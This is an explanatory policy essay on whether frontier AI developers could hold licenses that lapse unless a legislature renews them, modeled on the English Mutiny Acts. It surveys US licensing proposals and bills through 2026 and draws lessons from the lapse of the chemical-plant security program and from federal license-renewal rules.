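# Expiring licenses for frontier AI developers, modeled on Parliament's renewal of the army

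## What did Parliament renew, and why consider it for AI developers?

An expiring license would let frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, build the most powerful AI systems. It would end on a fixed date unless a legislature voted to extend it. The idea borrows from how the English Parliament controlled the army. From 1689, Parliament let the Crown discipline a standing army (a permanent, paid army kept in peacetime as well as in war) only under a statute that soon expired, so ministers had to ask Parliament to renew it.

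### The army and its short-lived law

James II, who became king in 1685, enlarged his army in peacetime and gave commissions to Catholic officers whom the law barred from holding them. After he fled in December 1688, an assembly called the Convention offered the throne to William and Mary, along with a list of complaints against James and a statement of the law. Parliament turned that document into a statute, the Bill of Rights, in December 1689, though official editions date it 1688. The *Bill of Rights [1688]* lists among its complaints that James had kept "a Standing Army within this Kingdome in time of Peace without Consent of Parlyament", and it declares that keeping such an army without that consent is against the law.

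The rule was also narrow, covering the army but not the navy. James Madison later gave a reason for treating the two differently when he defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. According to Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power*, Madison thought that a government could turn an army at home against its own people's liberties, but never a navy.

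William needed soldiers at once because war with France was beginning and James was landing in Ireland. He needed Parliament's consent to keep them, and he also needed a law against desertion, which officers could lawfully punish only through the ordinary courts. A regiment at Ipswich mutinied in March 1689, and within weeks Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act. British History Online has the full text, titled *An Act for punishing Officers or Soldiers who shall Mutiny or Desert*.

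In the preamble Parliament repeated the rule about standing armies and then gave its consent, judging it necessary "dureing this time of Danger" to continue several of the existing forces and raise more. It affirmed that nobody could be punished by martial law, but made an exception for soldiers who mutinied or deserted, on the ground that they needed quicker and more exemplary punishment than the usual courts could give. A court-martial, made up of officers, could now sentence any officer or soldier in pay to death or a lesser penalty for joining a mutiny, stirring up sedition or deserting. At least thirteen officers had to sit, none below the rank of captain, and nine of the thirteen had to agree to a death sentence. They could try a capital case only between eight in the morning and one in the afternoon. The Act did not cover the militia, and soldiers remained answerable to the ordinary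 courts for ordinary crimes. It ran from 12 April 1689 until 10 November "and noe longer".

The Act does not deal with money. A separate clause in the Bill of Rights barred the Crown from raising taxes without a parliamentary grant, so the Crown had to obtain the army's pay through votes of supply. Parliament therefore had two ways to control the army. It could refuse money, which left the Crown unable to pay the men lawfully. It could also refuse to pass a Mutiny Act, in which case the men would still be paid but their officers could no longer use courts-martial. Parliament still has a third, separate control over the size of the forces. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), ministers will continue to ask Parliament to approve a maximum size for each service, in a procedure called Votes A.

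The two holds worked separately in the years around 1700. Parliament had been extending the law for short periods. The *Mutiny Act 1695*, for example, continued several earlier Acts "for One Yeare longer". After the 1697 peace with France, Parliament let the law expire in the spring of 1698 and passed no new one for nearly four years. The Act that ended the gap, British History Online's *An Act for punishing of Officers and Soldiers that shall mutiny*, belongs to the session that opened on 30 December 1701 and took effect early in 1702, a few months before the next war with France.

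The special power to punish expired in 1698, leaving officers to deal with deserters through the ordinary courts, which Parliament had found too slow in 1689. The regiments continued to exist, and their soldiers were still bound to serve. Parliament did cut the army to 7,000 men in England during those years, but it did so deliberately, through a disbanding Act in 1699 and by funding only that number. Those measures also gave the remaining regiments the parliamentary consent they needed. The gap is poor evidence of how well discipline would have held in a hard campaign, since it fell almost entirely in peacetime.

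Parliament now passes a new Armed Forces Act every five years. Between Acts, the government can extend the law by up to a year at a time through an Order in Council (a formal order of the Crown), provided both Houses approve it first. The present law expires on 14 December 2026, as the minister told the Lords in Hansard's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025* (2025). The bill to renew it would permit yearly extensions to the end of 2031, and it returned to the Lords on 1 December, according to the list of stages in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026).

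The crucial contents of the current law are the powers and procedures for enforcing a service member's duty to obey lawful commands, according to *Armed Forces Bill* (2016), a government booklet on an earlier renewal. The Ministry of Defence adds that the same law now covers enlistment, pay and complaints, so an expiry in 2026 would remove much more than the one in 1698 did. People often describe the renewal more broadly, as if the forces themselves would cease to exist without it. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*, a report from October 2026, calls the bill Parliament's official consent to maintain standing forces. The minister who opened the Lords debate that July, in the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Armed Forces Bill*, spoke of a legal basis for their "continued existence". These descriptions are fair as constitutional doctrine, because the Bill of Rights requires Parliament's consent.

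### How a company makes and uses a frontier model

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialized chips, linked in data centers. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. The developer then trains the model further, for instance by having people grade its answers or by giving it programming problems that a computer can check, and adjusting the weights to make successful answers more likely.

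The total number of arithmetic operations in all this is the training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the first and longest stage a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

Under the rule, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text, about the scale of a large model of 2024, takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 2,800 years to do this, while 20,000 such chips would need about 52 days.

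Those figures are why so many proposals for AI regulation start with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties or needs a license. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and a run that large is hard to hide because it needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. But compute is only a stand-in for what lawmakers care about. Two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in ability, and as methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability.

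A trained model takes far less hardware to store and run than it took to train. If each of the 400 billion weights takes up two bytes, the model is 800 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A single server with eight large-memory chips can run it. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can use the model, even if the company no longer has permission to train another.

A developer can deploy a finished model externally or internally. External deployment gives people outside the company access to the model, usually through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the company's own machines. Some developers publish the weights instead, which they cannot later undo. Internal deployment is the company's use of a model for its own work, including research on the next model, whether or not it ever releases the current one. A company can run thousands of copies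 internally for months before anyone outside learns that the model exists.

A license could cover training above a threshold, either kind of deployment, or holding the weights. A fixed-term license lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. The company and its supporters therefore have to make the case for renewal, because the license ends if nobody acts. By contrast, an official who revokes a license for a fault normally has to identify the fault and defend the decision if the company goes to court. The Mutiny Act used a sunset clause, a provision that ends a statute, or part of one, on a set date.

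Licensing AI developers requires some terms that renewing the army did not, mostly because a model's weights still exist after the license lapses. A run-off is a period after a lapse in which a company may complete existing business but begin nothing new. Custody duties are duties to keep weights secure and models monitored, and they continue after the license lapses. Without them, a company whose license had lapsed could hold a dangerous model with no legal obligation to guard it.

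### Why compare the two

A standing army was dangerous because of its organization rather than its weapons, since a farmer might own a musket as good as a soldier's. Its officers commanded the only large body of men trained to act together on orders, and whoever commanded the officers could overawe everyone else, including Parliament. Frontier AI developers raise a similar worry. If a company's best model can do the work of thousands of skilled programmers, scientists or hackers, the few executives and engineers who control its weights decide what work it does, and internal deployment lets them decide this out of public view. They might also need far fewer willing people than any general ever has. A small group could therefore hold a decisive technology while everyone else relied on its good behavior. That is reason enough for concern without thinking these insiders wicked, just as Parliament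 did not need to think William a tyrant to worry about his army.

In 1689, Parliament feared standing armies but badly wanted one. It granted the Crown a power that lasted about seven months, rather than refuse and perhaps lose Ireland, or make the power permanent. The precedent appeals to anyone who thinks frontier AI is too useful to ban but too powerful to license permanently. Parliament also left the militia alone and dealt only with the force that worried it, much as a compute threshold would exempt most AI companies and cover only those using the most compute.

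The army arrangement is an imperfect fit for AI developers, and the biggest difference is the legal starting point. Keeping an army in peacetime was unlawful without Parliament's consent, whereas a private company may train any model the law does not forbid. A legislature would therefore have to create a prohibition before it could grant anyone a temporary exception. Parliament also controlled the army's funding, but developers get their money from customers and investors, so a legislature would have only the license as leverage. Enforcement would differ too. When the Mutiny Act expired, a court-martial's sentence lost its legal force that same day, without anyone having to intervene. A model would still run after its license expired, so someone would have to make sure that the company had switched it off.

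Many people have proposed licenses for frontier developers, but their plans contain only some parts of the army arrangement, and no published plan appears to copy all of it. Applying the whole arrangement to AI is therefore an inference from the precedent.

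## Which licensing plans for frontier AI exist, and do any of them expire?

Researchers, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed many ways to license frontier AI since 2023. Since June 2026 the White House has in practice decided when some of the most capable American models may go on general sale. None of these arrangements appears to give a developer a permission that expires on a fixed date unless a legislature votes to renew it. Under most of them, a regulator would approve or test each new model, usually just before release, rather than license the developer.

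### Approving a model, licensing a developer and letting a law expire

A government that approves models treats them much as the US Food and Drug Administration treats drugs. The company finishes a model, submits test results and waits for a decision. After approval, it can normally sell the model until the regulator finds a reason to stop it. Each new model needs its own approval, so the government decides again whenever the company has something new to sell, which could be three times in a year or not at all.

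A developer's license covers the company's continuing business, as a bank's charter does. The regulator can look at who runs the company, how it guards its model weights and what its staff do with unreleased models. The license can also have a fixed term. An American nuclear reactor's first license lasts at most 40 years, and the operator must get the regulator to renew it to keep running the reactor beyond that.

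Whether a regulator licenses companies or approves individual models matters most when the problem is with the company rather than the model. Suppose a regulator approves a model in January and discovers in June that the company's executives lied about its security. The regulator could refuse the next model, but it might have no grounds for withdrawing the January approval, since the model itself has not changed. The company could go on selling the model and using it to help build a successor. If the regulator had licensed the company instead, it could halt both by suspending the license.

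Parliament's Mutiny Act of 1689 made courts-martial lawful throughout the army until the Act expired, rather than licensing particular officers or regiments. The expiry of a Mutiny Act weakened the Crown. An expiry date on an AI licensing law would have the opposite effect, because companies would be free to train and release whatever they liked once the law ended.

The plans also differ in what happens when officials do nothing because they are busy, divided or under pressure. A model that needs approval stays off the market. If a company only has to notify the government and wait, as American companies do before a large merger, it can go ahead once the waiting period is over. A license with no end date remains in force.

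Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies on time to renew a fixed-term license from a federal agency generally keeps the old license after its term ends, until the agency makes a final decision. An agency could therefore let an AI license run on for years by not deciding on the application. Congress could prevent this by writing a different rule into an AI law or by keeping the renewal vote for itself.

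### The plans of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advocated licenses for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed in *Frontier AI Regulation* requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They saw licensing as a way to prevent harm, whereas penalties only punish it afterwards.

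Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that September under which an independent oversight body would license companies that build advanced general-purpose models. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain risk management, testing and incident reporting. This makes it the clearest early example of a plan to license developers.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a complete model law based on government permits, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group presented it as a comprehensive framework for advanced systems in an announcement reproduced in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, from the same year, sketched an approval process for the largest AI projects. The process would begin before training and continue after release.

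ControlAI, another campaign group, proposed separate licenses in *A Narrow Path* for large data centers, for training a model and for putting a model to a major new use. Unlike approval before release, licensing data centers reaches even a company that keeps its best model to itself, because the company still needs the chips.

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616. Under the bill, a new office in the Commerce Department would have checked whether the largest models could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, before companies deployed them.

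None of these plans became law. The political mood then turned, according to CSIS, and the federal government came to oppose state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Legislators, especially in the states, moved toward a milder requirement that developers publish a safety framework describing how they test for dangers and what they will do about them. A company that has published its framework needs no permission to train or release a model, so it has no license to renew.

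### How the White House came to clear models for release

Licensing returned in 2026 without a licensing law. In April Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a breakthrough in hacking ability in its new model, Mythos. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed. President Trump's executive order of June 2 started work on a voluntary framework for the most capable models, but expressly did not authorize anyone to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

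Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Export controls limit who may receive a technology abroad, and can also limit which foreign nationals may receive it inside the country. A service open to anyone would have trouble screening users by location and nationality.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly called this bad news. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

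The Center, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of Trump, calls the result de facto licensing. Its best evidence is that OpenAI held back a product that was ready because officials asked, and released it widely only after they agreed. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI had a real choice. The Center infers a threat because the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier, but it quotes no official making one.

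Officials have been deciding about one model at a time, with no published standard or term. Delay has favored the officials, because an export control normally stays in force until the department lifts it, and OpenAI waited for an answer. This is strict on the companies, but it reverses the army arrangement, in which William III had to ask Parliament for a power that would soon run out. In 2026 the companies ask the executive, Congress has no part in the decision, and the executive's control has no set end date.

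The Center wants a statute that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. An override would be a weaker check than the one Parliament had, because Congress would need a majority against the president to end a restriction, whereas Parliament could end the Crown's special power over deserters by doing nothing.

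The White House has meanwhile added to its demands. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three competing proposals would put powers like these into law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws, which matters because California has just proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies, according to the same paper. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed dies then, so the sponsors will probably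 have to start again in the next one.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Under the bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would verify the model's safety. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalize what the White House already does.

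As they describe it, though, the permission covers the model, so the company itself would not need a license to keep building frontier AI. Approval before release would also do little about a model that a company kept for its own research.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed outsiders. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties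 and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The draft would regulate more of what companies do internally through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and they rank SAFE as the strongest of the three.

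That ranking holds for how much of a company's work the government could control, but MONITOR looks stricter if officials fail to act, because a developer could not release its model until somebody approved it. Under SAFE, a model that had been tested and met the standards could apparently go ahead unless the Secretary stepped in. An expiring license would need MONITOR's default, that a company has no permission until someone grants it.

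The Secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress copied the one-year extensions of the old Mutiny Acts, a license could expire in less time than that.

The **FRONTIER Act** grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft relied on private audits after training and did not include licensing or review before release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals. On July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

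The July version requires licenses for auditors but not for developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. Larger developers have more duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

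For a very large developer, the figures rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Such a developer must also submit to review by an "independent verification organization" that holds a federal license. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, an ordinary auditor checks whether a developer follows the framework it chose, while the licensed organization judges whether the developer's safety practices are good enough.

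To get a license, an auditing organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, must revoke the license on certain findings, including that the auditor has lost its independence or has passed models that turned out to be inadequately safe. The second ground doesn't apply if the auditor had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it.

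The Under Secretary must also revoke a license if advances in technology have made the auditor's methods obsolete. This is close to an expiry, because an auditor could lose its license without doing anything wrong. But the Under Secretary would first have to find that the methods were obsolete, whereas under a fixed term the auditor would have to show that they still worked.

The Commerce Secretary has an emergency power over developers and can suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The July text sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

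Trahan's revision in November added the risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. It also made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills, since it contains no binding federal safety standards.

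### Other plans for testing, blocking and waiting

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, differs from their 2023 framework. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department that would be mandatory for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market. Because the bill would require developers to submit to a test but not to pass it, it would give the government less control than the senators' earlier license. In September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

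Other senators were negotiating a separate draft that month. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws.

The industry has its own proposals. In October the news site Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

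The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period differs from an expiring license because the permission that follows it has no end date.

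In nearly all of these plans, the government has to decide again when a company builds something new, whatever the date:

| Plan | What officials control | Who decides | When the decision comes up again | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | A developer's work on advanced models | Independent oversight body | No fixed date | Company has no license (inferred) |
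| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Testing before release | Energy Department | With each new model | Model waits for its test (inferred) |
| White House practice since June 2026 | Public release of a model | White House and Commerce Department | With each new model | Restriction stays, or company waits |
| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Risky training, and use of a much stronger model to build the next | Government | With each much stronger model | Company proceeds after the wait (inferred) |
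| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Auditors' licenses, and suspension of a model in an emergency | Commerce Department | Yearly audits | Developer carries on |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Internal and external deployment, and the pace of development | Commerce Department, including CAISI | With each new model, plus continuing oversight | Company proceeds if it meets the standards (inferred) |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Release of a model | New Commerce Department regulator | With each new model | Model stays unreleased (inferred) |

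### The dates that do appear

Some of the bills do contain recurring dates, but mostly for reviews. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary must reconsider the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year and the compute and money thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the Under Secretary misses a review, the old rules stay in force and no developer loses anything.

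The draft behind the FRONTIER Act had an expiration date with more legal effect. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Developers would then have needed Congress to extend the ban, or the states would have regained their power to regulate.

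This clause was meant to shield developers from regulation, but it resembles the Mutiny Act more closely than any of the licenses do. The clause gave the industry something valuable for a limited time, after which the industry would have to seek more. The November revision of the FRONTIER Act instead lets states pass stronger laws at once, so developers would have no temporary protection from those laws to lose.

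## Should the permission expire or the law that requires it, and how soon?

An AI law modeled on the army arrangement would need two main provisions. The first would forbid anyone to train a model above a compute threshold without permission. The second would give licensed developers that permission until a set date, say December 31, 2027. The legislature would renew the permission by passing a short bill that changed the date. If the bill failed, the prohibition would still stand, and developers would have to stop training these models once the date passed.

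The expiry date must apply only to the permission to develop frontier AI, so that the ban on developing it without permission stays in force when the permission ends. Anyone who copied the Mutiny Act could easily get this wrong, because that whole Act expired. It restrained the Crown only because permanent law elsewhere banned keeping an army without Parliament's consent and punishing soldiers by martial law.

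| Law that requires permission | Permission | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | No end date | Developer carries on under its license |
| No end date | Expires | Developer must stop, as the Crown had to stop using courts-martial |
| Expires | No end date | Developer is free of the law |
| Expires | Expires | Developer must stop if the license ends first, but is free once the law ends |

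A later legislature can repeal a prohibition that has no end date, but the developers would need to find the votes. That is hard in the United States, where a bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president can veto it. Renewing an expiring permission or an expiring law would face the same obstacles. A determined minority could therefore shut the developers down by blocking renewal of the permission, or free them from regulation by blocking renewal of the law.

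### What happened when the chemical-plant law expired

The United States has already let a security law for a dangerous industry run out. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran a program to keep terrorists away from hazardous chemicals, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes in its September 2026 report *Chemical Security*. By 2023 the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA (not CAISI, which tests AI), had classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, background checks and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order a plant to fix any problems they found.

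Congress had authorized the program only until July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). On July 26 opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the House bill, the senators left for their recess, and the authority expired on July 28. Two of the industry's trade associations had wanted the program renewed, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*.

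CISA's inspectors lost nearly all their powers at once, including the power to make plants report their chemicals, let inspectors in or carry out their own security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. Roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs but moved to a voluntary program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), by CISA's head of chemical security, reports that they had been making about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which had found a security gap.

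The plants went on making, storing and selling chemicals as before. They could keep their fences, lights and cameras, or stop paying people to monitor them. They could still run credit checks on new staff but could no longer have CISA compare names with the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. The people GAO interviewed at CISA and in the industry considered this the most serious loss.

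CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Four months into the lapse, Murray estimated that plants had made decisions about 36,000 people without a check, and that CISA would probably have caught at least one with suspected terrorist ties. The program's record roughly supports this, since it had found 13 people on the watchlist among about 500,000, or about one in 38,000. However, being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack, and Murray was arguing for renewal. CISA's officials told GAO in June 2026 that they had never assessed how the lapse affected security.

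More than three years later, Congress has still not revived the program, and restarting it would now be harder. CISA has no way to identify high-risk plants, and it no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, during wider cuts at the agency.

The program imposed duties on plants rather than licensing them, but an AI licensing law that expired would leave developers in much the same position as those plants. The regulator could no longer demand tests or send in inspectors, while developers would keep their chips, weights and customers and could start training a larger model the next day. The most careful developers might keep up their security voluntarily, as many plants presumably did.

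One reasonable argument for letting regulations expire is that they go out of date. In the Senate debate on the chemical program, Rand Paul argued that it burdened businesses and kept new firms out of the industry. GAO had found in 2021 that six other federal programs partly duplicated it. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order applies the same thinking to energy rules, giving them end dates that agencies can extend by up to five years at a time. FERC, the federal energy regulator, set an end date of December 5, 2026 for various rules. In November it sent the White House another rule, which the article suggests may extend some of them.

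AI rules may go out of date even faster, since a compute threshold that covers only the most capable models this year could miss some of them next year. But a legislature could change the threshold in the same bill that renews the permission, without letting the prohibition expire. Developers would want that bill to pass, so they would have good reason to offer evidence about which rules no longer made sense.

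### When the regulator does not answer

Even if Congress gets the prohibition right, a license could outlast its expiry date if an agency handles renewals. Under section 558(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a federal license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides on a timely renewal application. This is fair to ordinary businesses, which should not have to close because officials are slow. The same section makes it harder to revoke a license early, because the agency must first give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

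The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own version of the renewal rule. Most license holders must apply at least 30 days before their licenses end, but nuclear power plants must apply five years ahead (eCFR, *Effect of timely renewal application*). Entergy, which ran the Indian Point plant north of New York City, applied in April 2007 to renew licenses due to end in 2013 and 2015. Unit 2's license reached its end date at midnight on September 28, 2013, and the reactor kept running, as NRC staff recorded. The commission renewed both licenses on September 17, 2018 (NRC 2018). By then Unit 2 had run for almost five years past its original end date, and the application had been pending for more than eleven years.

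That delay may have been tolerable for a reactor, which was much the same machine in 2018 as in 2013. A frontier developer would probably have replaced its models many times in that time, and would have had no reason to complain about the delay.

Congress can override the rule, but section 559 requires the later statute to do so expressly. A licensing law that set a one-year term without mentioning section 558(c) would probably give developers one year plus however long the agency took to decide on renewal.

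In a mixed system, where Congress renewed the general permission and an agency licensed each company under it, the law would also have to end every company's license when the general permission expired. Congress chose the opposite for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each target. Like the Mutiny Act, Section 702 granted its power only until a set date. Democrats turned against an extension after President Trump picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), and the power lapsed on June 12.

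Under the law's transition rules, however, any authorization already in force continues until it expires, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Defense One (2026) reported that some doubts remained in June about whether the agencies could add new targets under the old approvals and whether every company would keep cooperating. If an AI law had a similar clause, an agency could renew every developer's license the day before the general permission lapsed, and the vote in Congress would have no effect for another full license term.

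The consequence of officials failing to act also matters when they examine one model at a time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and it would have to finish by a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

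Khan (2026), in a critique that takes its title from the proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this a mandate "whose failure mode is automatic permission". The rule would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. But Khan sees some merit in the plan because it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public. A week later, Anthropic published a contrasting plan that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests.

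Khan suggests a time-limited extension for missed deadlines instead of automatic release. That would help with an occasional late evaluation, but the law would still have to settle what happens when the extension runs out.

The default also affects who wants the regulator to be well staffed. If developers can release models whenever CAISI is late, a developer in a hurry gains from a weak CAISI, and so does a government that wants less regulation without repealing anything. Developers that have to wait for CAISI have a reason to lobby for more testers. Drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, when slow reviews were keeping their products off the market.

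### How long the permission should last

Suppose something is equally likely to go wrong at a developer at any point during its license, and only the next renewal vote can deal with it. The average wait for that vote is half the term, which is 30 months for a five-year term and six months for a one-year term. With a five-year term, there is also an 80% chance that the wait will be longer than a year.

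The average wait for a vote makes long terms look better than they are, because some problems don't appear at random. A company planning a risky step could take it the week after a renewal, when the next vote was nearly a full term away. But if officials had emergency powers like those in the SAFE and FRONTIER bills to deal with immediate danger, the wait would matter mostly for slower or more disputed problems, such as careless security or executives who mislead the regulator.

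Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of how much can change during a term. The company announced Mythos in April 2026 and had a second model, Fable, on the market by early June, about two months later. Two releases are weak evidence of a long-run pace, and companies often release revised versions of existing models, so the table also shows a pace half as fast.

| License term | Average wait for a vote | New models in the term, at one every two months | New models in the term, at one every four months |
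|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3 months | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| One year | 6 months | 6 | 3 |
| Two years | 12 months | 12 | 6 |
| Five years | 30 months | 30 | 15 |

At the faster pace, a developer with a five-year license would release an average of 15 more models between when a problem appears and the vote, compared with three under a one-year license. The models would probably also change more over five years, so legislators who judged the company on its first-year work would know little about what it was building in the fifth.

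Terms much shorter than a year bring less benefit than the table suggests, because legislators need time to gather evidence. If they stop taking evidence three months before each vote, anything that comes up later has to wait for the following vote. The average wait then becomes T/2 + 3 months, which is 33 months for a five-year term, nine for a one-year term and six for a six-month term. But with six-month terms, the legislature would spend half its time preparing for the next vote.

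The main argument for longer terms is that companies have to plan. Murray wrote that chemical plants could budget for security years ahead while the program was stable, and that CISA had supported long renewals for this reason. Developers and their investors have far more at stake than chemical plants do. The large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years, and data-center buildings and power connections last much longer. Investors in a new data center would prefer a license that lasts at least until the chips have earned back their cost.

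Over six years, a company with one-year terms would need five renewals, while one with a five-year term would need one. If each vote carried a 5% chance of refusal, the company's chance of keeping its license throughout would be 77% (0.95⁵) with one-year terms and 95% with a five-year term. The real difference is probably smaller, since legislators voting every year would have fewer new problems to react to each time. After a refusal, the data center would still have some value because its owner could rent the chips to scientists or to companies with smaller models. Lenders would still charge more for the risk, which smaller developers would find harder to afford than large ones.

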